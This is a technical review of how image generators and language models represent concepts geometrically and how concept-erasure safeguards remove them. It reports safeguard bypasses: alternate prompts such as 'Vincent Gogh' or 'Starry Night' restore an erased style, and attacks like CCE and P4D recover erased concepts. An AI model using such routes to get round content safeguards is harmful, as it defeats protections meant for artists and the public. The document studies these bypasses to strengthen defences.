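A working slider leaves open how the model itself arranges a concept. Take an image without a concept, change only the concept, and let $d$ be the resulting change in an activation. There are three plausible forms for $d$:

| Picture | Form of the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Line | $d = a\,v$, with the same $v$ for every image | A broader smile is a longer step in the same direction |
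| Subspace | $d = a_1v_1 + \dots + a_mv_m$, where the amounts vary separately | A style has its own amounts of colour and brushwork |
| Curve | $d = \gamma(t) - \gamma(0)$, where one number $t$ sets the position | Hair passes through "wavy" on its way from straight to curly |

Two measurements would distinguish a line, a subspace and a curve. The first is how many dimensions the activations span as the concept varies, which is one for a line and more for the others. The second is how many numbers it takes to locate an activation, which is one for a line or a curve and more for a subspace. Suppose three levels of a concept have activations at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), which span two dimensions. If the activations of all other images fall on the arch through these points, one number locates each of them, and the concept is a curve. If some also fall at points like (1, −1) or (0, 1), it takes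 two numbers, and the concept is a subspace.

Projection removes a concept by deleting whole directions, so the number of dimensions the concept spans matters more than the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A curve needs only one coordinate, but removing a curve that bends through four dimensions means deleting four directions, as many as for a four-dimensional subspace.

### Why theory predicts subspaces

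*Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect visual concepts to be subspaces. The argument concerns the score, the gradient of an image's log-probability, which also links Concept Sliders to the predicted noise.

Suppose that one concept $z$, such as style, determines one part of an image, and another concept $w$, such as subject, determines a separate part. If neither part depends on the other concept, the probability of the image is a product of separate factors. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score $s$ of an image $y$ is

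$$s(y\mid z,w) = s_Z(y\mid z) + s_W(y\mid w) + s_0(y)$$

Changing the style then changes only the first term. Wang and colleagues call this assumption causal separability. It has to hold for the noisy images at every sampling step.

The theory also implies that if a concept has $L$ possible values, its part of the score spans at most $L-1$ dimensions at any given noisy image. This is because the score for a mixture of values is a weighted average of the scores for the individual values, and the differences between $L$ points span at most $L-1$ dimensions. A concept made of several independent attributes spans at most the sum of their dimensions. For example, a style with five attributes and four options for each has 1,024 combinations but at most 15 dimensions.

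A concept that is simply present or absent would therefore need one dimension at each noisy image, and the direction can differ between images and steps. The theory gives the concept a single fixed subspace, but each vector in that subspace is a function over all possible noisy images, so the theory doesn't imply that adding the same list of numbers to every image would work.

The editing method accordingly finds the subspace anew at each step. For style, it compares the noise predictions for prompts that name 28 different styles and keeps the main directions in which they differ. If $\Pi$ projects onto those directions, the edited prediction is

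$$\epsilon_{\text{edit}} = (I-\Pi)\,\epsilon_{\text{orig}} + \Pi\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}$$

This replaces the style component with the component from another prompt, instead of setting it to zero.

Ten people compared results on 49 unlikely combinations, such as a nuclear power plant in Baroque style. They preferred this method in 47.6% of cases, against 16.4% for adding the style's score without a projection and 16.2% for an ordinary prompt. In the remaining 19.8%, they judged all three bad. The method also used the original prompt for the first fifth of the sampling steps to preserve the subject, so the projection may not be the only reason people preferred its results.

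With the prompt "a portrait of a king", adding "male" as a negative prompt still produced a male king, but replacing the sex component with the one for "female" worked. Wang and colleagues tried to make a nurse male using the difference between a buck and a doe. This failed, as the theory predicts, because antlers mark a male deer but not a male human. A concept that looks different in each kind of subject violates causal separability, so it may have no single subspace to remove.

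### Concepts that need a plane

Some concepts can't fit on a line because their values form a loop. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models arrange both the days of the week and the months in order around circles.

A circular feature spans a plane, but so do two unrelated directions. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that never occur together, as breeds of dog might be. Real activations meet these conditions only approximately, so the researchers score how nearly each feature can be split.

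The researchers also tested whether the models use the circle of weekdays. With prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circular representation doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

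Deleting one direction from a circle leaves much of the information. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced, deleting one axis can make three pairs of days coincide, but four distinct positions remain. Deleting both axes merges all seven. Engels and colleagues still regard the feature as linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace, though it doesn't lie on a line.

Image generators have a similar structure for camera angle. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, rendered pairs of spheres from many angles while keeping their centres on the same pixels, so that only perspective, shading, shadows and the ground indicated the angle. In all eight models tested, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt-α, the difference between the two spheres' features traced a circle as the camera angle changed, and the circle lay in one plane shared by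 all the scenes. In PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, this plane explained 71% of the variation in the difference in new scenes.

Yet when Ding moved PixArt-α's activations around the circle, by setting their position in the plane at blocks 2 to 12 on every sampling step, the objects changed instead of the viewpoint. When scanned household objects replaced the spheres, each pair of objects had its own plane rather than one shared by all scenes. An accurate reading from a subspace is therefore weak evidence that editing the subspace will control the picture.

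### Five degrees of one attribute in FLUX.1

Butt and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether concepts follow straight lines in an image generator, in the October 2026 study that introduced the steering method KANSteer. They described each concept at five ordered levels. The levels for hair were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily, and those for age ran from preteen to elderly. The five images in each set shared the same starting noise, and their prompts differed only in the words for the level.

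The researchers took their measurements from block 18 of FLUX.1-schnell, the last block that processes text and image separately, while the model generated each image in one step. For each of 4,096 image patches, they recorded the 3,072 numbers that the block adds to the representation. When they set these numbers to zero everywhere, the images no longer showed the requested attribute, so the block matters for these concepts.

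They then averaged the activations for each of the two end levels over 700 random seeds, took the difference between the averages, and tested it on other seeds. If a concept is a line, the three middle levels should lie along this difference. The score is the fraction of the displacement to each level that lies off the line, from 0 to 1. A correction for random noise ensures that a perfectly straight concept scores 0.

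This residual was above 0.4 at every middle level of every concept, and usually above 0.7. Butt and colleagues conclude that at best 30% of the displacement lies along the line, but this is probably a miscalculation. They call the measure a "residual norm", which suggests a ratio of lengths, although the paper refers to a formula that it doesn't print. If so, the share of the length along the line at a residual of 0.7 is

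$$\sqrt{1-0.7^2} \approx 0.71$$

If the residual is a ratio of lengths, a residual of 0.7 puts the displacement at about 44 degrees to the line, and its squared length is split almost evenly between the parts on and off the line. At a residual of 0.4, the part along the line is about 92% of the displacement's length. If the residual is a ratio of squared lengths, 0.7 does leave 30% of the squared length on the line, but that is still 55% of the length. The middle levels are well off the line under either definition, but less far than one would assume from the 30% figure.

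The residuals also can't show that the path is a curve. If five levels were evenly spaced around a semicircle, the middle three would have residuals of 0.92, 0.71 and 0.38. If the five were unrelated categories, each equally far from all the others, the residuals would all be 0.87. Both sets of values are broadly in line with those reported. Some of the concepts, such as the stages from caterpillar to butterfly, look more like categories than degrees.

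KANSteer assumes a curve. An encoder turns each activation into one coordinate $z$, and a decoder $\gamma$ turns the coordinate back into a point in activation space. Training makes differences between decoded points match the differences between levels, and it penalises coordinates that put the levels in the wrong order. To steer an activation $x$ by an amount $\alpha$, the method computes

$$x' = x + \gamma(z+\alpha) - \gamma(z)$$

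For example, if $\gamma(z) = (z, z^2)$, increasing $z$ by 1 adds (1, 1) from $z=0$ and (1, 3) from $z=1$. If $\gamma$ is a straight line, the same increase adds the same vector everywhere, and the method reduces to ordinary steering. The name comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate function of $z$ for each output.

The researchers fitted a line and a curve to the one-step activations, then used both in two other settings without refitting them. The table gives the share of the variation between levels that the line and the curve each left unexplained, and the FID between the steered images and images generated directly from prompts for each level.

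| Model | Unexplained, line | Unexplained, curve | FID, line | FID, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, one step | 0.619 | 0.467 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, four steps | 0.491 | 0.453 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.544 | 0.481 | 46.7 | 33.8 |

The curve was better every time, but it still left almost half the variation unexplained, so a single coordinate applied the same way to every patch of every picture is not a complete description either. In activation space, the curve's advantage was also much smaller in the two settings where the researchers hadn't fitted it.

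In the images, linear steering tended to leave an attribute at its starting level and then jump to the other extreme. Hair stayed straight and then suddenly became curly, whereas steering along the curve produced wavy hair in between. For facial expressions on FLUX.1-schnell, the linear edit meant to produce a neutral face moved very slightly in the wrong direction, as measured by CLIP.

A test that withheld two levels gives better evidence that the levels lie on a curve and are not five unrelated points. The researchers fitted both models to the first three levels and then steered towards all five. The curve again did better, with an FID of 61.7 against 89.1, and it left 0.547 of the variation unexplained against 0.694, so some regularity seems to extend beyond the fitted levels. Withholding a middle level and checking whether the curve passes through it would be a stricter test.

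### How much does the path bend?

Butt and colleagues also measured how far each fitted curve departs from the best straight line through it. Over the full range, the nonlinear share of the curve's variation was 25% for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression, so a straight line accounts for most of the variation in both.

These figures suggest a smaller departure from a straight line than the residuals do, partly because the two measure different things. The residuals measure how far the actual averages fall from a line fixed by the two end levels, while the nonlinear share measures how far a smooth fitted curve departs from its best-fitting line. The fitted curve also leaves out much of the actual variation, including any that doesn't follow a smooth path.

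The nonlinear share grew with the length of the section measured, which is what we would expect of a gradual bend. For a smooth curve,

$$\gamma(z+\alpha) \approx \gamma(z) + \alpha\,\gamma'(z)$$

with an error that shrinks roughly with the square of $\alpha$, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. On a circle of radius 1, an arc of 20 degrees never strays more than 0.015 from the straight line between its ends, while a semicircle strays by 1. Butt and colleagues accordingly describe linearity as a local approximation. This would explain why so many small edits with fixed vectors look good, and why long ones often damage the picture.

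### What a bent path means for removal

The KANSteer experiments compare degrees of an attribute, such as wavy and curly hair. Removal concerns whether a concept is present at all, and the experiments don't test nudity, named characters or artists' styles. A character's presence could shift a model's representation of every image in the same direction, even if the model represents hair texture as a curve through several dimensions.

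The geometry gives a reason to doubt that a single projection can remove a concept that comes in degrees. Suppose a safeguard projects out the difference between straight and coily hair. If the displacement from straight to wavy hair has a residual of 0.7, 70% of its length remains after the projection, and later layers could still use it to distinguish wavy hair from straight. Similarly, a direction estimated from fully explicit images might miss part of what distinguishes partial nudity from none, though nobody has measured the path from no nudity to full nudity.

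The remainder might not produce visible waves. The later layers might not respond to it, or might respond only when the deleted part is also present. Ding's result with camera angles shows that a representation's geometry can be a poor predictor of how an edit changes the picture.

If a concept follows a curve, its two extremes don't define everything in between, but linear methods that remove several directions may still erase it. The differences between the averages of five levels span at most four dimensions, so projecting out those dimensions makes all five averages coincide. Individual images could still differ in other ways.

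Subtracting a fixed vector is also a problem on a curve, because the direction that reduces the concept depends on the starting point. A vector that works on an extreme image may push a mild one off the curve. CASteer adjusts how much it subtracts for each patch but always uses the same direction at a given layer, so it can correct for the concept's strength but not for changes in the curve's direction.

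### Counting directions by refitting a probe

Another approach is to count the directions that carry a concept. The usual procedure, iterative nullspace projection, comes from research on language:

1. Train a linear classifier, or probe, to detect the concept in a layer's activations.
2. Project out the direction that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until no probe does better than chance.

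*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) describes the procedure as repeated updates to a projection matrix $P$, which starts as the identity matrix:

$$P_{i+1} = P_i - P_i\,u_i u_i^\top$$

where $u_i$ is the probe's direction in round $i$, scaled to length 1.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, applied this to small models that track a running state, such as whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. After a single probe direction was deleted, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained models. Researchers often use the effect of such a deletion to judge whether a model needed the information, but it couldn't show that here because the information had survived.

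Jiang's explanation uses an activation that stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$. If the probe uses the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate gives $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y from the second.

The same example shows that refitting can take more rounds than the number of directions a concept needs. Refitting takes two rounds here, one for each coordinate. But the difference of means points along (1, 1), and projecting out that one direction turns every $(y, y)$ into (0, 0). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found the same in practice when removing information about gender. One projection along the difference of means gave similar linear guardedness to repeated refitting, which needed several rounds. In Jiang's experiments, one kind of model needed an average of 66 rounds to hide a single odd-or-even value in a layer of 128 dimensions, a count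 that reflects the procedure more than the concept.

Refitting is more useful as a check that a deletion has worked. The check also needs a control, because removing many directions can damage a model whatever those directions encode. Jiang used random subspaces of the same size as a control. On the same odd-or-even task, deleting the probe directions removed 97% of those models' accuracy above chance, while deleting random directions removed none. On a task with nested brackets, however, deleting 100 random directions removed 59% of a transformer's accuracy above chance. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that in two of three language tasks, random projections did more harm than iterative nullspace projection. Two more precise methods avoided this problem.

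Even a successful deletion can leave behaviour unchanged. In one of Jiang's models, a new probe did no better than chance after 23 deletions, yet the model still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear trace of the value, or information that bypassed the edited activations. A concept in an image generator could survive deletion in either of these ways.

Nobody appears to have published a count of this kind for an image generator. SHIFT would be a fairly easy place to start, because it already trains a linear classifier on the text tokens in each of 19 blocks of FLUX.1. Retraining the classifiers on the steered activations would show whether they can still detect the concept. Comparing images generated with the classifiers' directions deleted to images generated with random directions deleted would show whether the classifiers' directions matter to the output.

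### One number, several lines

Sonthalia and colleagues call it fragmented linearity when a concept's direction holds within one kind of picture but not across kinds. They found a consistent direction for the step from two to three within every kind of picture in all 46 vision encoders. But a direction estimated from one kind agreed with the step in another kind better than chance in only 46.9% of comparisons.

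The results depended heavily on the type of encoder. In an encoder trained only to classify labelled images, 8 of the 12 comparisons between different kinds of picture were no better than chance. In a CLIP encoder, all 12 were better than chance. SigLIP, which like CLIP learns from images and captions, had average cosines of 0.65 to 0.86 within one kind of picture and 0.17 to 0.54 between kinds.

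Among the 46 encoders, those with more consistent directions within each kind of picture also tended to have directions that carried over better to other kinds. This correlation held for all ten concepts, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. Directions that carried over well also worked as classifiers on kinds of picture that the researchers hadn't used to estimate them.

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that age and object identity carry over more easily because their visual cues stay the same. Wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands, and a horse keeps its shape in a sketch. A handwritten 3 and three raised fingers share no such cue. By this reasoning, a cartoon character with a fixed appearance should be easier to capture with one direction than violence, which can look very different in different pictures.

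The experiment covers only the step from two to three, so it doesn't show whether one, two, three and four lie on a straight line. It supports the view that the concept consists of several short lines, which would together span a subspace. To remove such a concept, a safeguard would need examples of every kind of image in which the concept can appear.

### Where a straight line is enough

The evidence that concepts have preferred directions remains strong. *ELROND* (2026) finds directions in a model's prompt embeddings and compares them with random vectors of the same length. Its directions changed pictures of cats by 0.230 on a measure of perceived difference, against 0.068 for random vectors, and the gap was similar for dogs, cars, people and monsters. If concepts had no preferred directions, the random vectors should have had about the same effect as the ones *ELROND* found.

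In language models, one direction often accounts for most of a concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that projecting out a single direction removed an average of 66.3% of the separation between examples with and without a concept, leaving about a third in place. Projecting out random directions removed almost none. The 66.3% average is somewhat inflated because it excludes cases in which the projection didn't reduce the separation at all.

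Much of the disagreement about linearity comes from using "linear" for different properties. Butt and colleagues distinguish linearly identifiable concepts, which a direction can pick out, from linearly traversable ones, whose intermediate states lie along a straight path. The days of the week, which are arranged in a circle, are identifiable because each has its own direction from the centre, but they aren't traversable because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday.

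Neither ability determines whether projection can remove a concept. Projection can remove a curved concept completely if the deleted subspace is large enough. Even when a single direction detects a concept perfectly, the concept can remain after that direction is deleted, as the $(y, y)$ example shows.

A simple measurement can indicate in advance how well a single direction will work. Braun (2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*) tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a language model's behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the steering direction separated the two groups well. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates the behaviour. CASteer already records the activations for its 50 to 210 prompt pairs, so checking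 how closely the differences within pairs align would require no new images.

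## What is left when a direction is removed, and do more directions help?

A model can stop responding to an artist's name and still generate pictures in that artist's style. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which SPM and MACE had removed Van Gogh. Prompts containing "Van Gogh" produced pictures with no trace of his style. "Vincent Gogh" produced pictures that partly resembled the original model's, and "Starry Night", the title of one of his best-known paintings, brought the style back.

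SPM's gate, which responds to the concept's name, may explain part of this failure. But a direction estimated from a name has a similar limitation. The direction captures what the text encoder associates with "Van Gogh", but the title of one of his paintings may lead the denoiser to the same style through a different vector.

### Estimating a style from paintings

SAFREE builds its concept subspace from a list of phrases. SAFER, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, starts from a painting instead:

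1. Use Textual Inversion to learn a new word vector that reproduces the painting's style.
2. Put the new word into many prompts about different objects, and run them through the text encoder.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of the resulting embeddings and keep the strongest direction, $u_1$, which should capture what the prompts have in common.
4. Project out that direction with $P = I - u_1u_1^\top$, and multiply $P$ into the cross-attention weights so that the removal becomes part of the model.

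In example pictures, projecting out $u_1$ removed Van Gogh's style, while projecting out the second-strongest direction instead did not. But the prompts also share words such as "painting" and "style", so $u_1$ may include some of what painters have in common.

One painting can't represent an artist's whole output, so SAFER widens the subspace with others. For each new painting that an image encoder judges similar enough to the first, it estimates another direction and multiplies the projections:

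$$P = (I-u_1u_1^\top)(I-u_2u_2^\top)$$

The similarity rule keeps out irrelevant pictures, but it could also exclude paintings in an unusual style, which the first direction is most likely to miss. SAFER multiplies together the projections that remove each direction, and unless the directions are perpendicular, this removes less than the subspace they span. For example, take $u_1 = (1, 0)$, $u_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and an embedding of $(1, 0)$. Projecting out $u_2$ gives $(0.64, -0.48)$, and then projecting out $u_1$ gives $(0, -0.48)$. The two directions span the whole plane, so projecting out their subspace would have left nothing.

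The evidence for widening is a set of example pictures from attempts to remove Monet's style. A direction estimated from prompts that named Monet was enough to remove his style when a prompt used only his name, but not when it also referred to his water lilies. A direction learned from *Water Lilies* removed the style in that case, but left traces of it when the prompt referred to *Impression, Sunrise*. Adding directions from more paintings removed those traces. Chen and colleagues don't report scores with and without widening, so the size of the gain is unknown.

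The SAFER paper does report scores for the complete method. A style classifier compared generated pictures with real paintings, both for the artist whose style SAFER removed and for other artists.

| Style removed | Similarity to that artist, before and after | Similarity to other artists, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.89 → 0.30 | 0.68 → 0.48 |
| Picasso | 0.71 → 0.33 | 0.72 → 0.63 |
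| Monet | 0.69 → 0.40 | 0.72 → 0.68 |

SAFER removed more of each of the three styles than MACE (0.45 for Van Gogh) or SPM (0.55). The more of a style it removed, the more it damaged other artists' styles, with both effects greatest for Van Gogh and smallest for Monet.

For objects, SAFER had only a small advantage. Chen and colleagues removed each of ten kinds of object in turn and tested prompts with synonyms, such as "jet" for an aeroplane. CLIP still recognised the removed object in 8.0% of the resulting pictures with SAFER, compared with 10.5% with MACE and 23.2% with UCE. Recognition of the other nine objects fell from 98.6% to 91.1% with SAFER, but only to 97.4% with MACE.

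### From two vectors to three

*SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) varied the number of vectors directly. Many different word vectors can make a model draw the same character or object. Erasing one such vector also stopped others with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to it from producing the concept. Vectors that still produced the concept had cosine similarities of only 0.3 to 0.4 with the erased group.

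They then used STEREO's erasure procedure to remove either two or three of these vectors, and tested the result with CCE, an attack that tries to recover an erased concept. The attack succeeded in 85.3% of cases when they removed two vectors, but in only 3.2% when they removed three. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the third vector, and a fourth could have added little.

Projecting out three directions may still not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues chose three because the remaining vectors then had an average cosine above 0.6 with the subspace. But a vector with a cosine of 0.6 still has 64% of its squared length outside the subspace, and projection would leave that part unchanged. STEREO retrains the model instead, and the retraining seems to affect nearby vectors as well as the ones it targets.

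STEREO also damages image quality, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to pushing the concept away without specifying where it should go. SuMa instead maps the concept's subspace onto a nearby one. While Textual Inversion is learning a vector for Grumpy Cat, an early version of the vector produces a more general cat. SuMa uses several finished vectors $u_j$ to define the target subspace and the corresponding early ones to define a reference subspace. In each cross-attention layer, it trains the weights $W$ to reduce

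$$\sum_j \left\|W u_j - P_V W u_j\right\|^2$$

where $P_V$ projects onto the reference subspace, so the loss measures how much of the target lies outside it. A second term keeps the reference subspace in place. A third, from Concept Ablation, makes the model's noise predictions for "grumpy cat" match those for "cat".

The table compares SuMa with STEREO on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unprotected model had an FID of 17.0 on everyday captions.

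| Concepts removed | CCE success, unprotected | CCE success, SuMa | CCE success, STEREO | FID, SuMa | FID, STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer spaniel, garbage truck, golf ball | 84% | 12% | 5% | 18.3 | 27.3 |
| Three celebrities | 91% | 9% | 2% | 17.9 | 26.3 |
| Van Gogh's style | 86% | 5% | 0% | 17.2 | 28.0 |
| Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse, R2-D2 | 97% | 17% | 3% | 22.3 | 27.0 |

SuMa protected slightly less well but avoided most of the damage, except with the three characters. The reference subspace has to be far enough from the concept to remove it, but moving it further only adds damage. When Nguyen and colleagues used slightly later vectors for the characters, which already resembled the targets, FID improved to 17.7 but CCE succeeded in 83% of cases. Moving to earlier vectors raised FID to 24.0 without improving protection.

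FID on everyday captions is a weak test of how well an edited model still draws the concepts most similar to the removed one. When SuMa removes "garbage truck", the model draws a semi-trailer truck instead, but Nguyen and colleagues don't measure how well it still draws other trucks.

### Several prototypes for a broad concept

A broad concept such as violence, which includes both riots and gunfights, may need several directions. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, represent such a concept with several typical examples, which they call prototypes:

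1. Write 400 pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, and generate four images from each prompt.
2. Turn the images into CLIP vectors and subtract the vectors for images without the concept from those for images with it.
3. Sort the differences into $K$ clusters and take the centre of each cluster as a prototype.
4. For each prototype, learn a short sequence of token vectors that CLIP's text encoder maps to the same direction.

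During generation, the method picks the prototype $p_k$ most similar to the user's prompt $c$. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it uses the prototype as a negative prompt:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + s\,[\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t)] - \beta\,[\epsilon(x_t,p_k)-\epsilon(x_t)]$$

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced the share of I2P images that Q16 flagged from 35.6% to 5.2%, compared with 8.8% for SAFREE and 10.0% for AdaVD. It also lowered the attack success rate on P4D from 91.3% to 14.5%, compared with 38.0% for SAFREE. But it changed ordinary pictures more, with an FID of 45.1 against SAFREE's 36.3.

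Cai and colleagues tested removing sexual and shocking content with 1 to 128 prototypes. As the number rose to 16, detectors found less of this content, but the pictures also matched their prompts less well. Beyond 16, detections levelled off at a fairly low rate and the match to prompts mostly recovered.

The damage part of this curve is hard to interpret. For sexual content, Cai and colleagues measured how well images matched the prompt on the same I2P prompts they used to test removal. An image without nudity should match a sexual prompt less well, so a lower score may partly reflect successful removal. The curve also doesn't show what happens when a safeguard removes more directions from one image, because the method uses only one prototype per prompt. A larger $K$ gives it more directions to choose from but doesn't remove more of them at once.

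Some prototypes for broad concepts are close to harmless words. Cai and colleagues listed the words closest to each prototype, and one of the 16 for sexual content was close to "shirtless", "kabaddi" and "wrestlers". Some for harassment were close to "smiles" and "joyful", and one for violence was close to "stadiums" and "cheerleader". Five of the prototypes for illegal activity concerned graffiti, street art or murals. Pushing an image away from these directions could damage pictures of sport, happy people or legal murals, although the threshold limits how often this happens.

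The method uses one prototype for each artist's style. When it removed Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso together, it changed pictures in those styles less than SAFREE did (LPIPS of 0.44 against 0.56), but it also changed other pictures much less (0.18 against 0.52). A higher LPIPS is better for the removed styles and a lower one is better for other pictures, so each method did better on one of the two.

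### Why related concepts pay for extra directions

Removing many directions does little harm if they are unrelated to the rest of the picture. Token embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, so projecting out 16 random directions removes on average about 2% of a vector's squared length. Concepts related to the removed one lose far more because they share features with it.

Suppose three coordinates stand for "truck", "collects rubbish" and "tows vehicles". A garbage truck is represented by $g = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and a tow truck by $w = (0.8, 0, 0.6)$, so their cosine is 0.64. Projecting out $g$ removes $0.64^2$, or 41%, of the tow truck's squared length. If a second picture of a garbage truck adds a direction, so that the removed subspace covers the first two coordinates, the tow truck loses 64% of its squared length. A golf ball with no component along any of the three coordinates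 loses nothing.

SAFER's results for objects fit this pattern. After SAFER removed aeroplanes or cars, CLIP still recognised the other nine objects in 96.4% of pictures. After it removed cats, recognition of the other nine fell from 98.6% to 86.4%. Six of the ten objects in the test are animals, so more of them are similar to a cat than to a car.

Celebrities are a clearer test because they all share the features of a human face. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed 10, 50 or 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested whether a face detector still recognised 100 others. The detector recognised these others in 97.5% of the original model's pictures. They compared their method, OCE, with others including RECE, which is by Gong and colleagues. SPEED is another method that edits weights directly.

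| Method | Erased still recognised, 10 erased | Erased still recognised, 100 erased | Others recognised, 10 erased | Others recognised, 50 erased | Others recognised, 100 erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCE | 0.6% | 3.4% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| SPEED | 3.2% | 5.2% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| MACE | 1.9% | 8.0% | 96.7% | 93.2% | 91.6% |
| UCE | 2.5% | 58.7% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| RECE | 0.3% | 0.0% | 80.0% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
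| Concept Ablation | 25.5% | 0.8% | 87.3% | 32.3% | 11.1% |

The damage grew for every method as more concepts were removed. OCE's loss rose from 0.6 points to 1.6 and then 3.1, with no sign of levelling off. RECE removed all 100 celebrities but made most of the others unrecognisable. This experiment varies the number of concepts, not the number of directions per concept, but the same problem of shared features applies.

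### Rotating the weights instead of deleting a direction

OCE caused less damage than the other methods even though it treats all the erased celebrities as one subspace. It multiplies the cross-attention weights $W$ by a rotation or reflection $P$, where $P^\top P = I$. This changes the directions of the layer's outputs but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. For a single concept, OCE chooses $P$ to minimise

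$$\|PWC_1 - WC_*\|^2 + \|PWC_0 - WC_0\|^2$$

where the columns of $C_1$ are embeddings of the unwanted concept, those of $C_*$ belong to a substitute, and those of $C_0$ belong to concepts to preserve. A singular value decomposition gives the best $P$ in one calculation, without training.

The two goals conflict because a rotation can't merge two vectors. If the unwanted concept is at $(0, 1)$ and the substitute is at $(1, 0)$, any rotation that moves the first onto the second also moves the second somewhere else. OCE's rotation is therefore a compromise, and Sun and colleagues note that the resulting pictures may fall between the two concepts. A rotation is also reversible, so the edited layer loses no information. In the terms of Lu and colleagues, OCE avoids a concept rather than destroying it.

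When there are many targets, matching each one to a separate substitute creates further conflicts. OCE instead rotates the subspace of all the targets away from directions outside the subspace of the substitutes, while still preserving other concepts one by one. When erasing 100 celebrities, this left 3.4% of them recognisable and preserved 94.4% of the others, compared with 7.6% and 91.4% when they were matched individually. Using a subspace may have improved both results because it let the method choose a rotation that suited all the targets.

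OCE also did better than SAFER in the test with cats. With OCE, 0.2% of cats and 98.7% of objects of the other nine kinds were still recognisable, compared with 2.7% and 86.4% with SAFER. Removing a concept therefore needn't harm neighbouring concepts as much as projection did in that test. But OCE was weaker against attacks until Sun and colleagues added a step to resist them. That step reduced the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 12% to 1% and raised FID slightly, from 38.3 to 39.7.

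### Adding directions only when neighbours can spare them

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) introduces PARSE, which tries to avoid removing shared features. PARSE measures how each token (a word or word fragment) in the text encoder's vocabulary changes the denoiser's predictions, then ranks the tokens by how closely their effects resemble the unwanted concept's. It uses CLIP to check sample images for the highest-ranked tokens and drops tokens whose images don't consistently show the concept. For example, "fruit" may rank highly when the target is "apple", but most pictures of fruit contain no apple.

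The tokens that pass form the erase set, and the rest form the retain set. PARSE converts both into value vectors. Let the columns of $R$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the retained concepts. Before projecting out the erase directions $E$, PARSE removes whatever they share with the retained ones:

$$E \leftarrow \text{orth}\big((I - RR^\top)E\big), \qquad P = I - EE^\top$$

where "orth" turns the columns into perpendicular vectors of length 1. This also avoids the problem with SAFER's product of projections.

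If the tow truck is the only retained concept in the two-truck example, the formula leaves $w$ unchanged and turns $g$ into $0.64w$. The garbage truck becomes a weaker tow truck, which may be what the user wants. But PARSE can preserve what the two trucks share only by leaving it in both, so it can't remove a concept that is recognisable from the shared part alone.

PARSE's retain set averages about 40,000 tokens, which would normally span all 768 dimensions of the text embedding. In that case, $(I - RR^\top)E$ would be zero and PARSE would remove nothing. The method must therefore use fewer retain directions than the formula implies, and the trade-off between removal and damage will depend on which ones it uses.

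PARSE then tests the edited model for vectors $v$ that still produce the concept. It adds a direction only if the part of $v$ that is new and not shared with retained concepts is large enough:

$$\frac{\left\|(I-RR^\top)(I-EE^\top)\,v\right\|}{\|v\|} > 0.6$$

It repeats this at most five times, and the search usually converges within a few rounds, so the gains level off here too. Saha and colleagues switched off parts of the method to measure what each contributes to removing nudity:

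| Version | CCE success | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 84.9% | 14.23 |
| Full PARSE | 3.4% | 14.24 |
| Without added directions | 24.0% | 14.70 |
| Without protection of retained concepts | 4.2% | 15.20 |
| Without the vocabulary search | 64.0% | 15.35 |

The added directions cut the success rate by about 21 points, but the vocabulary search mattered more. Protecting the retained concepts reduced the damage without weakening removal, which suggests that the features they share with nudity were not needed to recognise nudity. The improvement in FID from adding directions is harder to explain, since this step only removes more from the model.

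The results for styles and objects need more caution. Saha and colleagues compared PARSE with eight other methods, and all eight have the same scores, to two decimal places, for removing Van Gogh's style as for removing Monet's. Their scores for garbage trucks also match those for parachutes. At least one set of scores in each pair is almost certainly mislabelled. The evidence on neighbouring concepts is also mostly example pictures, in which several methods that had erased garbage trucks could no longer draw a tow truck, while PARSE could.

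### Parts of a concept can return without the whole

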